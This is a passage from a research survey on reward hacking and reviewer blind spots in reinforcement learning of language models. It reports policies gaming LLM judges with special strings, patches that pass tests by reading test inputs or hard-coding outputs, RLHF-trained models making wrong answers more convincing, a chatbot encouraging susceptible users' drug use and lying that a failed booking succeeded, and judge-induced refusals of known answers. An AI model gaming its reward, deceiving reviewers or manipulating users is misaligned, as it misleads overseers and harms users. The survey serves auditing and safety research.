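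Lyu and colleagues trained these policies for 300 steps against seven judges. They trained all three policies against each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. Against each of the other three judges, which were held back for a later test, they trained the policies on hard problems only, for nine more runs. The last three runs used a policy with no added flaws. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. For each flaw, the researchers tracked the share of answers that had the flaw, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the flaw as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

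Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in six of those runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five it had neither. Policies never exploited a flaw with an exposure below 1.92. On hard problems, they exploited a flaw in 12 of the 13 runs where the highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight seeded runs where it was lower.

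Higher accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. One judge, which its developers had fine-tuned from another to check answers, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had raised the acceptance rate for "{" from 13% to 63%.

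False-positive rates alone still predict fairly well which flaws are exploited. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited flaw from the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited flaw higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 93.7% of the time. Most of the 14 flaws almost never get past the judges, so either measure rules them out. Propensity mainly helps to predict which of the remaining few are exploited.

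The 12 successes are not independent, because the runs share three starting policies. The researchers therefore trained six more policies, each with only two added flaws, including the two policies in the worked example. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in all six runs. But the researchers had trained a policy only if one flaw's exposure was at least 1.3 times that of any other. They dropped a pair of flaws whose exposures were too close, and nobody has tested the method on near ties.

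### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It had solved the easy ones in five to seven. The explanation lies in how GRPO adjusts each score for the group's average and standard deviation. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, scoring 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The average is q, and the standard deviation, with the usual correction for small samples, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The result for an accepted answer, called its *advantage*, is

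(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 each if it accepts six. In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. A flawed answer that fooled the judge therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

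To become more common in training, a flaw must also be accepted more often than the group average, since rejected answers receive a negative advantage. The boast from the example, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, has an average advantage of about +0.9 when q is 21% and slightly below zero when q is 64%. Training would therefore make the boast more common on hard problems, where q is low, and slowly make it less common on easy ones.

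The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting policy, where one run used hard problems and the other used easy ones. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse. Some flaws did not spread on easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4. The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

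An auditor can include this effect by measuring q₀, the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts, and replacing exposure with

propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

This score identified the same 12 flaws. It separated exploited flaws from unexploited ones slightly better than exposure did (99.3% versus 97.4%), mainly because it ranks flaws on easy problems lower.

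### Blocked flaws and later takeovers

A developer who knows about a flaw can block it with a rule that rejects it whatever the judge decides. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one flaw blocked and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the winning flaw in three of them. In two of those three, they blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate, and the flaw that won the original run won again. In the third, they blocked the original winner, and the flaw with the next-highest exposure won instead.

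In the fourth run, exposure predicted that the fake system notice would win, but the boast won. The judge accepted 30% of answers with the notice, barely more than the 26% it accepted across all the starting policy's answers, so training barely favored the notice. False-positive rates predicted none of the four winners, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the researchers had picked runs where exposure and false-positive rates predicted different winners. When the original winner was blocked, the next flaw began to spread rapidly only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had.

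Exposure predicts only which flaw spreads first. In six runs another flaw spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one run the policy first exploited "{", which the judge accepted 69% of the time. Ten steps later it began to exploit "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, and which had replaced "{" by the end of the run. At the start, "Thought process:" had an exposure of 1.46, lower than that of any flaw that a policy exploited first.

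The group average explains the change. At the start it was about 21%, and both flaws had acceptance rates well above that, so the more frequent one earned more rewards. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average approached 69%. Only a flaw with a higher acceptance rate could then gain, and only if the policy kept producing it. In the first run of the worked example, the empty claim of proof had the higher acceptance rate but had vanished from the policy's answers, so the boast kept its lead. An auditor should therefore keep a flaw in the blind-spot map if the judge nearly always accepts it, even when its exposure is low.

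### How far the exposure results reach

The experiments used one small policy, one type of mathematics problem and 14 flaws that other researchers had described. A larger policy might find a flaw outside the list, and exposure can't rank a flaw that nobody has measured. The winning answers were also crude enough for a simple rule to catch, unlike an invented citation.

The artificial propensities are the greater limitation. In the main runs, flawed strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without them, the policy's exposure to all 14 flaws together would have been below 0.03, even if the judge had accepted every one. That is about 70 times lower than the exposure for any flaw that was exploited first. If the timing rule held at exposures this low, which nobody has tested, exploitation would begin after about 11,000 steps. However, real fine-tuning data can contain flawed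 examples, and Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which a share of about 1% of the data was enough for the behavior to return during reinforcement learning.

Measuring propensity takes much less compute than training, since 4,000 samples are about 5% of the answers that one training run generates. If a flaw never appears in those samples, the rule of three puts its propensity below 0.075% and its exposure below 0.2. The threshold of 1.92 applies only to this setup, and a developer with a different batch size or a longer run would need a new one.

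Newer judges may also have fewer weaknesses to exploit. The researchers considered two judges released in 2026. One accepted "{" on 85% of problems and accepted almost no other string. The other accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems, so the researchers did not train against it.

### When the judge rejects correct answers

A policy can often work around a judge's false negatives, but Yue and Vance describe a case where the workaround was itself harmful. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so guessing had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the guess.

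The judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, gave each answer a probability of being correct. At the ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted so many wrong answers that the policies rarely abstained. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For Llama, the new threshold was about 98%, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it a 96% chance of being correct.

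Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained policy on former states that had not appeared in training. It said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions it could answer correctly before training, but it still named almost all the present-day capitals it could name before. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had made it stop answering without removing its knowledge of the capitals.

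To check that those few verdicts were the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge, changing only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals of other former states that Llama refused | The same for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

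Each figure averages two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With no rejections, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%. The effect also appeared with a far more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the official answer key. Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the list accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them.

Llama refused 95% of even the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. The 0.5 reward for abstaining helps explain this. The strict judges accepted 13% to 45% of correct answers about former states, so a policy that treats the whole category alike gets more reward by abstaining. They accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about present-day states, so there it gets more reward by answering. The difference between the two categories was thus one of degree in the judges but nearly all-or-nothing in Llama, and less sharp in Qwen than in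 Llama.

Ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the loss, because the strict judges mainly changed which questions the policies refused, and neither accuracy nor the abstention rate shows that. For comparison, Yue and Vance trained other policies with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, which made them abstain about as often as the policies trained by the strict judges. Per 100 new questions, the comparison policies refused 26.6 questions whose answers they knew, and the judge-trained policies refused 25.5.

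A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges rejected the same answers. At the same strictness, the vote rejected 10 of the 12 correct answers for Llama and 11 for Qwen, and the trained policies refused to name 95% and 85% of the capitals they had known. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no such refusals. Using the policy's own answers to set the reward worked nearly as well. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question before training and rewarded the answer that at least 20 of them agreed on, or "I don't know" if there was none. Averaged over both models and three sets of questions, this matched training with the answer key, and the policies refused to name only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they knew.

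The judges' false positives spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy usually learned that answer only for that question, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors with a recognizable form did spread, and when the researchers rewarded long wrong answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This supports defining a blind spot as a describable class of outputs, because an error can carry over to new questions only if the rewarded or rejected answers share a feature the policy can learn.

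Yue and Vance suggest that, before training, the auditor should collect the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, run the judge on them and count the rejections for each kind of question. For Llama, this count correlated moderately with later refusals across ten kinds of question when the judges were strict (a rank correlation of 0.65), but the correlation was only 0.14 with lenient judges. The count also depends on how the auditor groups the questions. Questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds, 18%, because most of the capitals questions in training concerned familiar countries. An auditor who grouped all capitals together would have missed the questions about former states.

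The researchers wrote their list of former states after noticing that judges doubted them, which could have exaggerated the effect. In a fresh set of 2,569 questions, they found a similar loss on those that ask which country a place is in. Llama refused 83% of the country questions it had reliably answered, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections. These results are for short factual answers, and the researchers have not shown the same effect in longer writing.

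### Biases added to a judge on purpose

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade open-ended answers against a written list of criteria. A real judge has many biases at once, so they added one at a time, setting the reward to an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each feature on both instruction following and health questions, for eight combinations in total.

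The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight. It never learned to use blessings in instruction following or the rigid format in health answers, and the researchers suspect that both were too rare there for the policy to discover in time. That would fit the exposure account, but they did not test it by varying how often each appeared.

For the other six, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before exploitation began. This ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. If 10% of good answers and 5% of poor ones contain a blessing, the ratio is about 2.1. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

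| Feature rewarded | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Rigid format | Instruction following | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | Step 116 |

Within each task, features with higher ratios took off sooner. Wang and colleagues think that training on the task makes a feature more common if it happens to accompany good answers, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. This agrees with Hahm and colleagues' finding that selection amplifies a bias linked to quality. However, there were only six runs, and both late cases involved self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain the delay.

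The bias toward self-praise, which the policy exploited last, did the most harm. After training with an unmodified judge, the policy scored 47.4 on a health benchmark, up from 42.8 before training. It scored 44.4 when the judge gave a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. The self-praise bonus also led to the lowest score in instruction following. An auditor who ranks flaws by how soon a policy will exploit them should therefore also record how harmful each one is.

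A general benchmark could have hidden the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers, the instruction-following policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without any bonus. The researchers suggest that the LLM judge may share some of the preferences that the policy had learned to exploit.

### Flaws that training never rewarded

In all these experiments, the policy found a flaw by producing output that exploited it and receiving a reward. A policy could also learn about a reviewer's flaws by reading about them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran an *auditing game* in which four teams investigated a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with an open model, Llama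 3.3 70B.

The researchers first trained the model on documents written for the experiment, which described 52 supposed errors of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalize advice to see a doctor. The researchers then used pairs of the model's own answers to train it to prefer the answer that exploited more of these errors. These pairs covered 46 errors. They held back five others and removed every example in which their classifier found that one of the five appeared or could have appeared.

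The model also began to exploit the five held-back errors more often, although no training pair had rewarded it for doing so. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the 46 errors more and the five less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that their filter let through some answers that could have exploited one of the five errors but did not, and that imitating these answers taught the model not to exploit it.

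The model had learned about the five errors from the documents, so the result doesn't show that it could discover new ones. In another test, the researchers put news articles in the prompt, one of which described a new preference of reward models. The trained model followed this preference only slightly more than it followed preferences attributed to others, such as a mathematician, and the difference was within the margin of error. The training reward was also artificial, because it came from a language model that counted the exploited errors rather than from a real reward model.

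The five held-back errors are still a difficulty for a forecast based on exposure. Exposure treats each flaw separately and uses the starting policy's propensity for that flaw. In Sheshadri and colleagues' model, rewarding some flaws raised the propensity for others. A policy that has read about its reviewer's errors could therefore start producing flaws it almost never produced when the auditor sampled it.

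## Human reviewers before and after training for approval

Forecasts based on exposure treat a flaw's false-positive rate as fixed during training. This is reasonable for a string such as "{", which looks the same to an LLM judge at every step. But a false argument or a faulty program can become more convincing during training, so more reviewers might accept the same kind of mistake afterward. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with paid reviewers and two models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

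### The 2024 experiment

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the second task, it wrote programs. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different reward models. One imitated human verdicts on answers and arguments for this task. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a reviewer. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.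 The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each argument against the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts.

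Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could have risen merely because the trained model failed on different questions, where mistakes were harder to spot.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
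| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which restates the results. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If correctness had stayed constant, the changes in approval and wrong verdicts would mean that, per 100 answers, these reviewers accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more correct ones.

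### How the mistakes changed

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. This evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant at first, but it became more convincing after training, and one reviewer cited made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The starting model's arguments also sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, whereas the trained model's arguments consistently supported the wrong one.

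The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Reviewers who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. A reviewer accepted one such program that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, was clearly organized, and had an error that was easy to find.

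A reviewer's false-positive rate is an average over the mistakes a policy makes, so it can change even if the reviewer does not. Suppose reviewers accept 10% of wrong programs with an obvious error and 75% of those without one. If 30% of the wrong programs have no obvious error, the false-positive rate is 29.5%. If training raises that share to 58%, the rate rises to 47.7%. These invented numbers roughly reproduce the rise for programs.

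In this example, a blind-spot map with a separate rate for each class would still be correct after training, and only the average would be out of date. The invented evidence is a harder case because the fabrications became more convincing. An auditor who had measured how often people accept arguments with fabricated evidence would have had the right class but an outdated rate.

### Controls and limits

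Reviewers used the full three minutes for arguments from both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the model was trained (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain their additional errors. Between 71% and 90% of the reviewers, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

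Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the rise.

However, rewarding correctness does not keep outputs easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than before. The two results are compatible because a correctness reward favors neither mistakes that fool people nor readable work.

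The 2024 experiment covered only two tasks and gave reviewers little time. With an hour, they might have caught many more mistakes. The reward for programs also came from a simulated reviewer, although real people supplied all the verdicts in the table.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had originally planned to build on the experiment, raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They report that the code gave the reward models the question, the answers and the argument, but never the story, so the reward models could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy saw so little of each story that GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the text it was given.

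Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original result for the general reward model, in which accuracy slipped as the reward rose. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story information but kept the rest of the new setup, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but not the whole difference between the studies.

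The programming task had a milder version of the issue. Cutoffs removed part of the problem description in about a third of cases, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story to simulate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is a reasonable argument for withholding the story from the reward model, but it does not explain why the policy should lack it too. If the policy cannot find the right answer, it can raise its reward only by producing more persuasive arguments.

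The critique weakens the experiment as evidence of what ordinary training does, but the measured change in human error still stands, because the reviewers had the passages and did accept more of the wrong answers. Nobody has repeated the human part with the corrected setup. The critique also suggests an easy first check for auditors, which is whether the reviewer's input contains the information needed to reach the right verdict.

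### Why the remaining errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues predict the same kind of change for AI systems that do safety research. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers.
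2. On these tasks, looking correct and being correct can differ.
3. Training removes mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves, or reinforces, those they miss.
4. Later human review is therefore less likely to catch a typical remaining mistake.

The third step has a simple mathematical form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when optimization begins, the direction in which a behavior changes depends on its covariance with the reward under the starting policy. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers. Let f be the chance that the reviewer accepts a given answer, and suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βf) and rescales. Then, among the wrong answers to one prompt,

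rate of change of the average false-positive rate as β grows = variance of f

A variance is never negative, so the false-positive rate cannot fall under this idealized training. It stays the same if the reviewer is equally likely to accept every wrong answer, as when the reviewer's errors are purely random. It rises fastest when the reviewer catches some kinds of mistake reliably and misses others. The formula doesn't give the number of wrong answers that remain, because training can make mistakes both rarer and harder to spot.

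In the corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues showed that accuracy could rise to 72%, but they did not measure whether people found the remaining 28% of answers, which were wrong, harder to catch. Suppose reviewers accepted 70.2% of these wrong answers, the rate Wen and colleagues found after training. About 20% of all answers would then be both wrong and accepted, compared with about 24% at the start, when 51% of answers were wrong and the false-positive rate was 46.7%. The model would be better overall, but reviewers would be much worse at catching the mistakes it still made.

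Kirchner and colleagues provide more direct evidence that optimization can make mistakes subtler. They trained a model to play both a "helpful" role and a "sneaky" one, which was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier model. They then retrained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the process. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to hide a single flaw in otherwise sound work. People also judged the later sneaky solutions less accurately, although this result came from a pilot study with design problems. Because the experiment deliberately rewarded wrong answers, it shows that a model can learn to make such mistakes, but not that training for approval produces them.

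*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, fits the argument less well. The researchers trained a reward model on how conversations had changed people's political opinions, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For two open models, the larger with 405 billion parameters, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The selected replies also contained more factual claims, and the number of claims was the best predictor of persuasion. When the researchers told the larger model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The extra falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of making more claims, rather than something selection favored because people failed to notice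 it. However, the study measured changes of opinion and did not ask participants to find errors.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make "alien" mistakes that reviewers miss because people rarely make them. One of their examples is a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. None of these experiments separates such mistakes from ordinary ones. Their paper reports no experiments of its own, but it proposes a suitable kind of test, using tasks that only experts can check. A policy would train for non-experts' approval, and the experts' verdicts would serve as the reference standard.

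### When the reviewers are users

Paid reviewers usually judge answers to someone else's question, but when users rate answers to their own messages, each message also contains information about the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a policy can do with that information. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

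In one setting, users told a chatbot about a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. Some gave it a good rating if it encouraged them, and the rest did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An average false-positive rate hides this kind of blind spot. If 2% of users are susceptible, and all of them reward harmful encouragement while nobody else does, the rate is 2% over all users but 100% among those the policy has learned to target. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. The blind-spot map therefore needs to record which reviewers make the error as well as which outputs cause it. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are less exposed to targeting, because the policy usually has no information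 about the individual who will judge its answer.

The problem did not show up on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, where the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original. The researchers also tried using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. When a booking tool had failed, the chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of making the booking. This is what we would expect from Bowkis and colleagues' argument, since the filter blocked the obvious behavior and left a subtler one that still earned good ratings.

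Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how many real people would reward such answers. Meta has tried a milder version with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users would mark a reply with a heart. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier models, none optimized for hearts, correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts those models received.

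They then trained new models partly on this reward. The version that gave it the most weight received 28% more hearts in a live test, so the reward model was still right about the direction of the change. But that version's scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and too much optimization led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" An audit that checked only whether the reward model could predict users' reactions would have missed these problems, because the reactions became a worse guide to quality.

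Users' ratings can also change when they learn the consequences of an answer. In a human study in *RLHS* (2025), people gave a model trained on immediate feedback an average rating of 3.74 at first, but 2.65 in hindsight. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the model's actual usefulness. Delayed ratings could therefore serve as a reference standard for advice whose results appear within days or weeks.

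### Induced and naturally arising errors

Researchers often study misleading outputs by inducing them, for instance by telling a model to deceive or training it on deliberately flawed examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector developed this way would also work on mistakes that nobody had deliberately induced.

Wen and colleagues used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The original version compared the activity for two short texts, one in which an AI answered "yes" when asked if it was helpful and one in which it answered "no", and used the difference as a sign of bad behavior. Earlier researchers had tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program, the probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. Wen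 and colleagues improved the probe and confirmed that it worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from their own trained model.

A sleeper agent may leave a clear internal trace because it has learned to switch between good and bad code, while a model trained for approval may have no internal sign that its program is wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation. Chandna and colleagues argue that the missing stories put the 2024 study closer to the induced cases than its title suggests. Even so, nobody had written the model's mistakes for it, and the detector still failed.

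### Helping reviewers keep up

People might compensate for more convincing mistakes by becoming more suspicious, but they seem to need to learn the right answers to do so. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, so participants did not learn to distrust the wrong assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend, so these errors were also induced. A developer could still apply the result by regularly showing reviewers the reference verdict on some of the outputs they have judged.

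Other forms of help have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers that people judged correct were wrong. The share was 41.9% when people saw the model's reasoning and lowest when they saw points for and against the answer.

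Improving reviewers' checks may matter more than improving their displays. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and confidently missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault. The reviewers in the 2024 experiment had the same weakness when they relied on a few simple tests.

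Another approach is to train the policy to produce work that is easier to check. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model in its helpful role earned rewards for correct solutions that the small verifier also scored highly. People judged these solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The model solved more problems than before training, but fewer than a version trained only for correctness.

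A developer can measure reviewers' false-positive rate again on outputs from partway through training, whatever help the reviewers receive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one for programs, from 29.6% to 47.9%, the developer would need about 110 wrong outputs from each version of the model. Reviewing these roughly 220 outputs at ten minutes each would take about 37 hours, plus time for the correct outputs mixed in with them.

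## Audits and failures of reviewers already in use

Researchers can also study reviewers that developers have already used to train or compare models. Test suites are the easiest to study, because many are public and anyone can rerun them. A suite accepts any program that works on the inputs it tests, even if the program fails on every other input.

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects, was to fix how a web framework sends the contents of a memory buffer. An AI model wrote a patch (a proposed code change) that sent the word "memoryview" regardless of what the buffer contained, and the patch passed the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept such patches.

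### Attacking a test suite

SWE-bench Verified includes the developers' own fix for each bug, which can serve as the reference standard. Rajan audited 49 of its tasks as follows:

1. An attacker model reads the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the known fix. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. The auditor runs the patches that the attacker is confident in against the project's tests.
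3. The auditor discards any passing patch whose text matches the known fix, ignoring spacing and comments.
4. For the remaining patches, another model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report describes. The auditor runs this program on the known fix and on each patch.

Rajan calls a task *hackable* if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the known fix. The rows for Claude Sonnet 5.5 show averages over three runs.

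| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the known fix | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a measured flaw rate depends on the attacker as well as the reviewer. It also rises with more attempts. Each run of the stronger attacker found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35 of the 49 (71%). A policy in training may make far more attempts, but it never sees the known fix and nobody tells it to cheat, so these rates don't predict what it will do. With only 49 tasks, a measured rate of 22.4% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%, and all the tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

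The comparison with the known fix was essential. For three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 seemed to have hacked, every passing patch was the correct fix. When Rajan hid the known fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix, and the attacker described one as the "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The attacker may also have memorized some fixes, since the benchmark is public.

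A bug can have several valid fixes, so a different result does not prove that a patch is wrong. The last column of the table is therefore a stricter measure. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's patches and judged that a clear hack had been accepted in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%).

Models' benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these checks. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass by any means. A modest difference remained after Rajan pooled the three attacker runs and compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass.

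### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan examined 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks to see what policies actually submit, rather than what a test suite would accept from an attack. Researchers had used these attempts to train an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The tests had served as the reviewer, since the researchers kept each attempt because its patch passed them.

Rajan checked 873 patches whose text differed from the known fix, each from a different task, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on an input that the task described. A language model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of all 873 patches), 91 to be harmless differences, such as a change in ordering, and 18 to be unclear. A second model, which did not see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either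 verdict is enough. No person checked the verdicts, and all the judges came from one company, so they may share blind spots.

Some of the wrong fixes targeted the tests directly. One detected the random numbers that the test would use and returned answers from a prepared table. Other wrong fixes were ordinary bad work, such as a login component that no longer checked for a secure connection.

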